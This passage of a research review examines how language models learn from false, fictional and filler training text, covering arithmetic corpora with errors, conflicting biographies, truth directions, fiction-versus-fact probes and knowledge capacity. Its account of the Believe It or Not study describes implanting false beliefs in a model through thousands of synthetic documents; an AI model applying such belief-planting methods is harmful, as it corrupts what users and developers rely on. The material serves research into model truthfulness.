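In the example the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. The pairwise test doesn't have this problem when only one false answer is possible, as with a consistent rule.

For the 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors, the correct answer won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. It received 77.6% of the probability when compared with only the false answer used in the corpus, but 59.0% when compared with all possible false answers. The pairwise methods therefore overstated the model's preference for correct answers by a factor of three to four.

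The share has its own weakness, because a model that is bad at arithmetic spreads probability over many wrong answers and scores low even if its training data contained nothing false. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no errors, where a perfect score would be 100%. On a set of 18 possible false answers, the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7% and the 3.5-million-parameter model only 64.1%. A share above 50% is therefore good evidence that a model prefers the correct answer, but a share below 50% may only mean that the model is bad at arithmetic.

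### Random errors and consistent rules

| Share held by the correct answer (50% = no preference) | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, both solutions of each problem in the corpus | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Random errors, one solution of each problem in the corpus | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| One consistent false rule, one solution of each problem in the corpus | 47.3% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

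When the wrong answers were random errors, the largest of these models had a modest preference for the correct answer. Results from the two corpora agree at 86 million parameters but not at smaller sizes, so Krestnikov considers the effect established at only one of these four sizes. With five possible errors, moving the correct answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.59 raises the average training loss only from about 1.498 to 1.514, so training does little to remove the preference.

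The models had no preference between the correct rule and a consistent false one. The correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in the main corpus, where each problem appears with both solutions. The first version of the paper described such results as a slight preference for the false rule, but the false answers were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When both answers had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

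The one exception came from a separate series of corpora that Krestnikov built to test whether false rules that take longer to describe are harder to learn. The simplest rule in that series corrupts a single step and leaves the rest of the derivation correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model favored the correct answer 55.6% of the time, and the smaller models favored it more often. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result, but it makes it too strong to say that models never filter out a consistent falsehood.

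The same series undermined the idea about compression. As the false rule grew from one stored constant to 64, the correct answer's share against the single false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible false answers stayed roughly flat, between 51% and 56%. The first share rose because the models got worse at predicting which false answer would appear, not because they favored the correct answer more.

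Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 problems by picking the most probable token at each step, since users see the answers a model writes. The 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors solved 52.8%, against 35.5% for the one trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. Part of this gap arises because random errors split probability among many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most probable without exceeding 50%. The gap is therefore not evidence of a preference for truth, but it does have a practical benefit. A model may still give the right date when a thousand web pages each give a different wrong one, but it is more likely to get the date wrong when all thousand repeat the same error.

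Krestnikov also ran a test on Wikipedia, replacing the names, places and dates in half of the paragraphs. One version used a single fixed mapping throughout, and another used random replacements. Models trained on the fixed-mapping version gave unseen true paragraphs a higher probability than their consistently altered versions in only 45.9% to 48.7% of cases. The result for random replacements isn't interpretable, since nobody can list all the false paragraphs they could produce.

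### Errors that a model can predict

A consistent rule is predictable, unlike random errors, and it also produces fewer different false answers. To separate these effects, Krestnikov fixed the list of possible false answers to each problem, about 17.5 on average, and scored every model against that list. Only the method of choosing the false answer for the training text changed. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts to add to the correct answer, so a model could learn the pattern. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits. In another version, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it.

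| How the corpus chose its false answer | Share at 474M | Share at 3.08B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | not run |
| From two digits | 49.2% | not run |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One consistent rule (scored against its single false answer) | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

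The correct answer did worse when the model could predict the error. At the largest size, both results from unpredictable methods were still slightly above 50%, while the one-digit method pushed the share clearly below 50%.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the one-digit pattern selects, so the models had not come to prefer the false system. Combining the two figures gives roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 23% to the selected false one, and a third to answers that neither system would give for that problem. It looks to me as if the models had only half learned the one-digit pattern.

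Krestnikov notes that the low share could reflect either a shift toward the false system or less confidence in the correct answer, and that the saved results don't show which. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

In these runs, cleaning the data helped much more than enlarging the model. With a consistent false rule, the share was about 50% at 418 million parameters and about 49% at 3.08 billion, so a model seven times as large was no better at rejecting the rule. Removing the false answers raised the share to 97% or more at every size in that range except one, where it was 96.4%. The conditions were extreme, however, because half of all the solutions were wrong and the models had no other knowledge with which to check them.

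### How often each answer appears

When the false rule is consistent, its frequency largely decides the outcome. Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and false solutions for the 3.5-million-parameter model:

| Correct / false solutions in the corpus | Problems on which the model favours the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

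These results are pairwise comparisons, which are a sound measure here because each problem has only one false answer. They don't show that the model exaggerates the majority view, because a model that copied the frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 in the second row and would therefore favour it on every problem.

Random errors are less damaging, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct answer 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems where the answers had equal lengths. Most of the probability still went to false answers, but it was split among them.

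### Conflicting facts in pretrained language models

Krestnikov trained models from scratch. Other researchers have further trained models that had already learned from web text, using contradictory claims about invented people.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models of between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters on contradictory text. They wrote biographies of 2,000 people and gave half of them a second biography with a different university or employer. When completing a sentence about a person with two biographies, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split just as evenly. Rewording the prompt changed which answer the model ranked first for 49% of the people with GPT-2 XL and for 65% to 69% with the other models.

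The models stored both conflicting facts distinctly but selected between them unreliably, which differs from the "blurred picture" in the argument about web text. In GPT-2 XL, the conflict became visible only in the last eight of 48 layers. Before those layers, the model's confidence rose much as it did in a matching model trained on only one biography per person. Pham and colleagues found no general mechanism for resolving such conflicts.

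An older study, *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), trained LLaMA-2-7B on descriptions of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five descriptions in one style and five in another that gave conflicting facts, so the model could use style to choose between them. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of test pairs, and the scientific report over the novel in 61.8%. It showed no preference between social media and novels. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of pairs. The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't merely matching styles.

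They suspected that the model had learned during pretraining which styles tend to agree with the rest of the text. To test this, they added neutral passages supporting one side or the other for some of the people, then checked which side the model favored for the rest. The preference for newspapers disappeared when both styles had equal support, and it reversed when the novels' facts had nine times as much. Frequency therefore matters in a second way, because a model can learn from the facts it can cross-check how much weight to give a source on the facts it can't. These experiments used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training after pretraining, and the "novels" were templates with openings such as "Once upon a time", so the percentages may not carry over to real books.

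Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model accept facts that contradict what it had already learned, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting one false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The false fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. It then affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and the model usually still affirmed it after a debate in which another model pointed out the contradictions.

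It mattered most that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly. Their realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether they credited the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none. This fits poorly with the formality result, though replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the effect somewhat. With the number of documents held at 40,000, making them more varied hardly changed the answers to direct questions but made the model apply the false fact much more widely.

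Facts that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The 70-billion-parameter model had learned a great deal of other physics that conflicted with the new claim, while Krestnikov's models had not.

### How far this applies to fiction

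An invented world usually follows its own rules, and a popular one may have thousands of pages of fan fiction that follow them too. Krestnikov's results suggest that a model would not filter out such a world merely because it is false. But those experiments gave the models no cue for telling the true and false systems apart. Most fiction has several, including dialogue, narrative tense, characters' names and chapter headings, and the training objective rewards a model for using them.

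The arithmetic experiment in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* trained a model on equations that each began with the name of the agent who wrote it. The name was a cue to whether the equation was true, because some agents were right most of the time and others were wrong most of the time. Each operator had a true meaning and a consistent false one, such as addition and subtraction. Probes of the model's activations just before it answered recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy. Probes for an unrelated answer were less than 50% accurate. The model had apparently computed both answers and selected one according to the agent.

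The model also made the right choice for some agents on an operator they had never used in training, provided that other agents were clearly divided into truthful and untruthful groups. It lost this ability when each agent was right about different things. Novels may be easier in one respect, because a whole book signals its genre far more often than once per sentence, but harder in another, because an excerpt doesn't begin with a reliable name.

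Other work suggests that models can pick up such cues on their own. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues showed that a toy model can learn to separate true statements from false ones when true statements tend to occur together. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that models learn more from text when it carries an arbitrary tag that previously marked useful text.

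Fiction also contradicts fact less often than one would expect from the maths corpora. A novel about an imaginary detective isn't about any real person, so it doesn't displace a true answer. When novels do contradict reference works, they often contradict one another too. A hundred political thrillers may have a hundred different prime ministers, so their false claims are more like random errors than a consistent false rule.

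Conventions that many authors share are a more likely source of harm. In thrillers, a blow to the head commonly knocks someone out for an hour and leaves no lasting injury. This is a coherent falsehood that medical texts contradict. Suppose a corpus has 800 passages in which the victim wakes up unharmed and 200 that describe concussion accurately. If the context gives no clue to the kind of document, the best prediction gives the thriller version a probability of 80%, even if fiction makes up only a twentieth of the corpus, because the prediction depends only on the passages that address that question. A developer could balance the two by removing 600 of the thriller passages or by adding 600 accurate ones, which would keep the novels in the corpus.

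Such a convention also has consequences that other text contradicts, which may help models learn the truth. When Krestnikov added tasks that checked the results of a false rule against other kinds of problem, the correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov did not measure the share in these runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Web text offers many more such checks on what a head injury does than on the year of a minor battle.

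## Whether models keep fiction apart from fact

As the first section explained, training penalises a model for blurring novels and reports together wherever the text contains a clue to its kind. A novel usually gives such a clue within a few lines and remains a novel for the next hundred thousand words. This counts against the argument about web text, which assumes that a model trained on both kinds of text will blur them into one picture.

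Suppose one document in twenty is fiction, and fiction is ten times as likely as other text to open with a line of dialogue. The odds that a new document is fiction start at 1 to 19, and an opening line of dialogue raises them to 10 to 19. If the next sentence reports a character's private thoughts, and that clue is equally strong, the odds become 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. A third such clue raises the probability to 98%. Real clues overlap, so the probability would rise more slowly, but a long text contains many of them. A network that keeps this estimate in its activations can use it to predict every later word.

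If this reasoning is right, models should represent genre wherever it helps them predict text. It does not follow that they also represent truth, or that they use either representation when they answer questions.

### How a truth direction can arise

Ravfogel and colleagues assume that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. A page where someone calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to include the claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

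To study this, they built an artificial language in which each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example might pair the capital of France with "Paris" and Churchill's nationality with "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Nothing in the style shows which examples are true.

A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first pair and adjust its confidence in the second. When there are many possible attributes, this check lowers the average loss on the last token by

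H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 nats if half the examples are true, 0.50 if 80% are, and 0.06 if 99% are. Training therefore rewards telling truth from falsehood most when the corpus contains equal amounts of both. This counts against the claim that mixing true and false text leads a model to blur the two, at least where falsehoods cluster.

The simplest network in the study has one attention layer, which averages information from earlier tokens, and a normalisation step, which rescales the result to a fixed length. Write *g*(*x*) for the correct attribute of subject *x*, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) for the subject to which attribute *y* belongs. Let *e* and *u* be the vectors that the network uses for input and output tokens. After a subject and an attribute, the layer contributes

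ζ(*x*, *y*) = −α₁*e*ₓ + α₂*e*[*g*⁻¹(*y*)] + β₁*u*[*g*(*x*)] − β₂*u*[*y*]

where the α and β coefficients are positive. In words, the subject adds a signal for the attribute that the network expects, and the attribute subtracts a signal for itself. If the statement is true, these signals largely cancel, and so do the two signals for the subject. The squared length of the vector is then smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ than it is for a false statement. Because normalisation scales up short vectors and scales down long ones, the network's next prediction is more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

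Normalisation also allows a flat boundary to separate the activations for true statements from those for false ones. The direction across that boundary is a linear truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their toy network's output at the first attribute has no such boundary without normalisation.

They then trained a version in which the network learned all its parameters, using 512 subjects and 99% true examples. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but was still as confident after a false statement as after a true one. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. It appeared even later when only one example in a thousand was false, and did not appear when every example was true. In this setting, removing every false statement from the corpus would therefore remove the training incentive to represent truth.

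The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1% of the events were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label applies to events that the article presents as not having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation would be labelled certain-false even if the sentence is true. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, but it doesn't show that false claims do.

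### From the toy model to Llama

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with small conventional transformers and simple English sentences, paired so that both were true or both were false. The models again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, which had learned from ordinary text, by asking it to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear classifier using activations from the middle and late layers separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. Shifting the layer 11 activations toward the average for true statements tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so this direction affects what the model writes. The researchers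 did not show that Llama computes the direction by cancellation, and they think it unlikely that a real model uses exactly the toy mechanism.

In the toy data, "truth" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. By that standard, "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is as true as a statement about a real detective, because nearly all the text about Holmes agrees on the address. A truth direction of this kind would not distinguish well-known fictional facts from real ones. It would also classify a coherent falsehood as true if most of the corpus repeats it. A model needs some further representation of who is real, or of what kind of text it is reading, to keep Holmes out of a history of the London police.

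### Inferring the speaker

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that models infer what kind of speaker produced a text. Besides running the arithmetic experiment described in the previous section, they tested Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on TruthfulQA. They trained a probe to predict, from Alpaca's activations on the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful.

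The probe reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%, which is above random guessing but still a weak signal. It did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, and it improved as the model processed more of the question. Since the model hadn't written an answer yet, the probe must have been using something about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it. The probe beat chance within all but one of the six largest topics, so topic alone doesn't explain the result.

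Fine-tuning gave stronger results. The team trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts:

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, automated judge | Truthful answers, human judges | Separate set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
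| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers made it more truthful. Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on trivia had no such effect. The gain also extended to whole categories of questions that they had left out of training, including one that covered myths and fairy tales. They conclude that fine-tuning moved the model toward a truthful kind of speaker that it had already learned to represent.

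However, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and Alpaca may partly have learned to say no. On the separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by about five percentage points, which is within the margin of error of roughly ten, although training on false answers clearly lowered it. The experiment is better evidence that a model can switch between kinds of speaker than that it has a sound idea of truth. Switching may be enough for fiction, because a novelist is one more kind of speaker.

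### Impossible events and invented names

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for a distinction closer to the one between fiction and fact. They compared sentences about events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (chilling it with snow), impossible (chilling it with fire) and inconceivable (chilling it with "yesterday").

For each pair of categories, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in little else, subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's activations. They then used these directions to classify sentences from other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, and sometimes much better.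 The probability a model gives to a fantastic sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether it represents the event as possible.

Smaller models did worse. During the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, the direction for nonsense appeared first, followed by the direction separating probable from impossible events. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find hard, came last. Some apparent blurring of fiction and fact may therefore come from too small a model or too little training rather than from novels in the corpus. However, the models came from four families with different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

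These directions would not identify a realistic novel, in which everything described could happen. Testing whether a model recognises invented people and places is more relevant, but such a test can easily measure something else. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguishes real from fake names in six ways, including a linear probe and a single neuron. One method uses only the length of the vector that represents the name at the model's input, which is shorter for unknown names. That signal is available before the network has computed anything, and it may reflect only how often the name appeared in training. A probe that separates Napoleon from an invented general could likewise be detecting fame rather than whether the person existed.

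*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a better comparison because it includes well-known fiction. It draws on lists of fictional cities, diseases and medicines, and finds that models' representations separate known fiction from fact more clearly than they separate unfamiliar inventions from fact. This suggests that a model is less likely to mistake Middle-earth for a real place than to mistake a plausible ministry in a little-known thriller for a real one. More text about an invented world, such as fan fiction and plot summaries, could therefore help a model recognise that world as invented.

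### Reporting facts and beliefs

A model could represent all these distinctions and still use words such as "may", "must" and "believe" badly. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models on their use of such words. In one experiment, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. The toy must be in the third box if the story rules out the other two, but it may be in either remaining box if the story rules out only one.

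Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters chose the right word 80% to 95% of the time, and models with 7 or 8 billion did so 51% to 72% of the time. The weakest model, Qwen2-7B, scored 51.2% but was right on both versions of a story only 2.4% of the time, so it nearly always gave the same word regardless of the evidence.

The other experiment used stories in which one character moves an object without another character noticing. The models had to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". Even the larger models were right only 61% to 73% of the time, and no model got all eight statements right for more than 5.6% of the stories. All the models did better on statements of fact than on statements of belief.

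The study tests whether models choose words that fit the evidence. Despite its title, it doesn't compare fiction with fact, since every story in it is invented. The models are at least two years old. Larger models did much better than smaller ones in the same families, which suggests that scale helps here.

*Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests models for a related weakness with 13,000 questions. When a user states a false belief and asks whether they hold it, the right answer is yes, but models often reply that the belief is false. Models were 80.7% accurate when the belief belonged to someone else and 54.4% accurate when it belonged to the user. This gap suggests that the models have some concept of belief, since a model without one would have trouble with both kinds of question.

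A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), tested 10 models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true information than for false with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". Models that checked the facts in their written reasoning did worse on false beliefs than those that didn't, and adding one instruction could reverse the failure.

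When it should report what someone thinks, the model instead identifies the statement as false and corrects it, which is nearly the opposite of confusing fiction with fact. An instruction could hardly fix this if the model had never learned the difference between a fact and a belief. Later training to correct users may be partly responsible, so we can learn little from these results about the mixture of text in pretraining.

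### Training on invented events

None of those tests adds fiction to a model's training. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing so in *FictionalQA*. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe them in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They continued training several pretrained models on batches that averaged 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

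To test what the models had learned, the researchers wrote questions about the events and kept those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents. Accuracy on multiple-choice versions rose reliably, and rose more in larger models. Training on web text alone had no such effect. Larger models were therefore better at absorbing invented facts, as one would expect if the documents gave no reason to doubt those facts.

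The researchers also measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted the answers to real trivia questions, which were unrelated to the invented events it was learning about. Its predictions became somewhat worse, but they followed a similar trend when the model trained on web text alone, so the invented events probably weren't the cause.

This is mild evidence against general blurring, but it doesn't show that the model stored the events separately as fiction. The documents looked like ordinary web pages, and the researchers had avoided fantasy and science fiction. A model that treated every document as fact would have given the same results. The trivia questions also weren't about the invented events, so they couldn't show whether the model had learned something false about, say, a real city where one of the events was set.

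It is also unclear how much the models learned about particular events, because accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models may have learned patterns in what GPT-4o invents, such as the kinds of names and outcomes it tends to produce, and used them to guess.

Documents that do look like fiction may have a different effect. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on LessWrong, describes fine-tuning a model on false documents with various introductions. A flat statement that the document was false made little difference, but attributing it to a known fiction author significantly reduced the model's belief in it, as did a credible expert's denial. This is one person's small experiment, but it fits the idea that models respond to cues that were common in pretraining.

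People are a useful comparison because they know when they are reading a story. In *Learning Facts from Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had students read short stories containing true and false statements about the world, then tested their general knowledge. The students learned from both kinds of statement, and the false ones led them to give wrong answers even about fairly well-known facts.

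In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned readers that the stories might contain errors, but these readers relied on the errors just as much as readers who weren't warned. Having readers press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. Knowing that a text is fiction doesn't stop a reader from absorbing its incidental facts. A language model could have the same problem even if a probe found that it represented genre perfectly.

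### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a model says that a man who was knocked unconscious for an hour can safely drive home. It may have learned this from thrillers, but the answer alone isn't enough to identify the cause of the error.

The model may never have learned that such scenes follow a convention of fiction, or it may have learned this but not used it when answering. It may also have treated the prompt as the start of a thriller and continued it correctly. In that case nothing is wrong with its world model, although the answer would still be dangerous if the user wanted medical advice.

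Rewording a question can show whether a model is answering within a story. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) tests whether models have a fixed picture of the world, and so answer consistently, using several wordings of a yes/no question about the same statement, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" Comparing the answers to those two questions would also help here. If a model gets the first wrong and the second right, it has learned the fact and was probably answering the first within a story. The question about the injured man needs a similar pair, one version written like a thriller and the other like a call to a clinic.

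Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents containing false facts. They also took a copy without this training and tried to persuade it of the same facts with the most convincing of 20 prompts. Both models used most of the false facts in practical tasks and in rough calculations several steps removed from the facts. But when the researchers told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted model's apparent belief fell substantially, while the document-trained model's fell only slightly. The prompted model's activations also still differed between the false facts and true ones. Together, these results indicate that the prompted model had been role-playing.

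If the model still answers wrongly when the question is reworded, researchers can next train a probe to separate passages of fiction from passages of fact, then test it on new books and topics. The passages should match in style and in how familiar their names are, or the probe may detect only those features. If several kinds of probe fail, the model has probably not learned the distinction. If one succeeds, researchers can edit the model's activations along the probe's direction, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with Llama. An edit that corrects the answer shows that the model had learned the distinction but wasn't using it.

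| What went wrong | Question reworded to specify the real world | Probe on unseen books and topics | Edit along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the distinction | Still wrong | Fails | No reliable direction to edit |
| It learned the distinction but didn't use it | Still wrong | Succeeds | Can correct the answer |
| It answered within a fictional frame | Right | Usually succeeds | May correct the answer without rewording |

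A failed edit does not settle the question. A model may also represent a passage's genre accurately without connecting that genre to a fact it learned from a thriller much earlier in training. The probe should therefore also be tried on the model's activations for the medical question without a story.

The remedy depends on why a model gave a fictional answer. If it answered as though the prompt were part of a story, a clearer prompt is enough. If it can distinguish fiction from fact but doesn't do so when answering, it may need different training after pretraining, and removing novels from the corpus would be an indirect fix. The case for changing the pretraining text is strongest when the model never learned the distinction, though a larger model might learn it from the same text.

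## What uninformative text costs in stored knowledge

Text can harm a model without teaching it anything false. A list of product serial numbers may be accurate, but a model trained on it uses computation, and perhaps storage, on details nobody will ask about. Novels are full of such details too. If text like this leaves much less room for useful facts, fiction could weaken a model's knowledge even if the model never treats it as fact.

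### Counting knowledge in bits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this effect by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name, a pronoun and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program picked nearly all of these at random, so a model couldn't deduce them and had to store them. Each sentence came from one of 50 templates, so a biography rarely appeared twice in the same words.

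A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and a person's details take about 47.6 bits altogether. Names take storage as well, because the model has to learn which *N* of 160 million possible names are in use. For a model with *P* parameters, the capacity ratio is

*R* = *N* [log₂(*N*₀ / exp(*p*₁)) + log₂(*S*₀ / exp(*p*₂))] / *P*

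Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names, *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, *p*₁ is the average loss on a name, and *p*₂ is the average total loss on one person's details. A model that gives every combination of details equal probability has *p*₂ = log *S*₀, which makes the second term zero. A model that always gives the correct details probability 1 has *p*₂ = 0 and scores the full 47.6 bits per person. Stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" don't count. A million complete biographies come to about 55 million bits.

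Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models' depth and width made little difference. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

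The exact limit depends on what one counts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares these figures with an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which measures what a model retains about individual training samples. Memorisation levelled off in that study too, and as the data grew further, models kept less about each sample and more knowledge that applied generally.

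### Seven parts filler to one part knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with what they call junk data, which were biographies of people drawn from a separate set of 100 million. The useful biographies made up one eighth of the tokens. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times as long. The people in the junk biographies rarely appeared more than once. A footnote gives their average number of appearances as 0.05 to 0.2, although the stated proportions imply 0.35 to 1.4. Either way, the models learned almost nothing about them.

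The table extrapolates the measured ratios to a model with 1 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest models in the study.

| Training text | Exposures of each useful fact | Length of training | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 1× | 1 billion bits |
| Useful text only | 1,000 | 10× | 2 billion bits |
| Random filler added | 100 | 8× | as little as 50 million bits |
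| Random filler added | 300 | 24× | about 330 million bits |
| Random filler added | 600 | 48× | about 670 million bits |
| Random filler added | 1,000 | 80× | about 770 million bits |
| Highly repetitive filler added | 100 | 8× | 1 billion bits |
| Random filler added, useful text marked | 100 | 8× | about 500 million bits |
| Random filler added, useful text marked | 300 | 24× | 1 billion bits |

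A billion bits can hold about 20 million complete biographies, and 50 million bits can hold about 900,000. So at 100 exposures, the filler could cut the useful knowledge stored to a twentieth.

Longer training recovered much of the lost knowledge, but the published ratios overstate the recovery. Allen-Zhu and Li report that filler lowered stored knowledge by factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3 after 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, all measured against a model with 100 exposures and no filler. Compared with a filler-free model that also had 1,000 exposures, the last factor is about 2.6.

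The repetitive filler, which described only 1,000 people, did no harm. The useful biographies were as far apart in training as they were with random filler, so forgetting between appearances can't fully explain the damage from random filler. A more likely reason is that a model soon learns the 1,000 people, after which their biographies produce little loss and barely change its parameters. Each new random person produces a large loss, and the resulting adjustments disturb what the model is learning about everyone else.

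Marking the useful text reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. The model had to learn on its own that the facts following the token would come up again, and real domain names may predict this less reliably.

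The people in both the useful and filler sets were imaginary, and the sets differed only in how often their facts were repeated. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the truth of the training text matters.

A developer could also try to make up for the filler with a bigger model. At 0.05 bits per parameter, storing a billion bits would take 20 billion parameters, if the ratio held at that size. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training this model would take about 160 times as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model on useful text alone. Marking the useful text and training for 300 exposures would take 24 times as much.

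### How much architecture matters

At 1,000 exposures, GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all stored about 2 bits per parameter, and so did a version of GPT-2 without its MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately.

Differences between architectures appeared at 100 exposures, where GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much knowledge as LLaMA and Mistral. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to the gated MLP, a version of the MLP block that is slower to train. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. It used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet GPT-2's capacity was only 1.3 times as large at 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times as large at 100.

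*Physics of Language Models, Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports a much worse result for mixture-of-experts models, finding that one with 32 experts may acquire a tenth as much knowledge as an ordinary model at 100 exposures. It also introduces Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Adding these layers recovered about half of the knowledge lost by using a gated MLP and at least half of that lost by using a mixture of experts. Linear models, which compress the context into a memory of fixed size, held about 40% more knowledge than transformers but could follow far fewer steps of reasoning.

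For most of these designs, architecture matters much less than random filler. The tenfold figure is an exception, but it concerns facts that appear only 100 times, and those are the facts filler damages most.

### Biographies mixed with real web text

Random biographies are a poor imitation of web text. In the closest follow-up, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed the same kind of biographies with real web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

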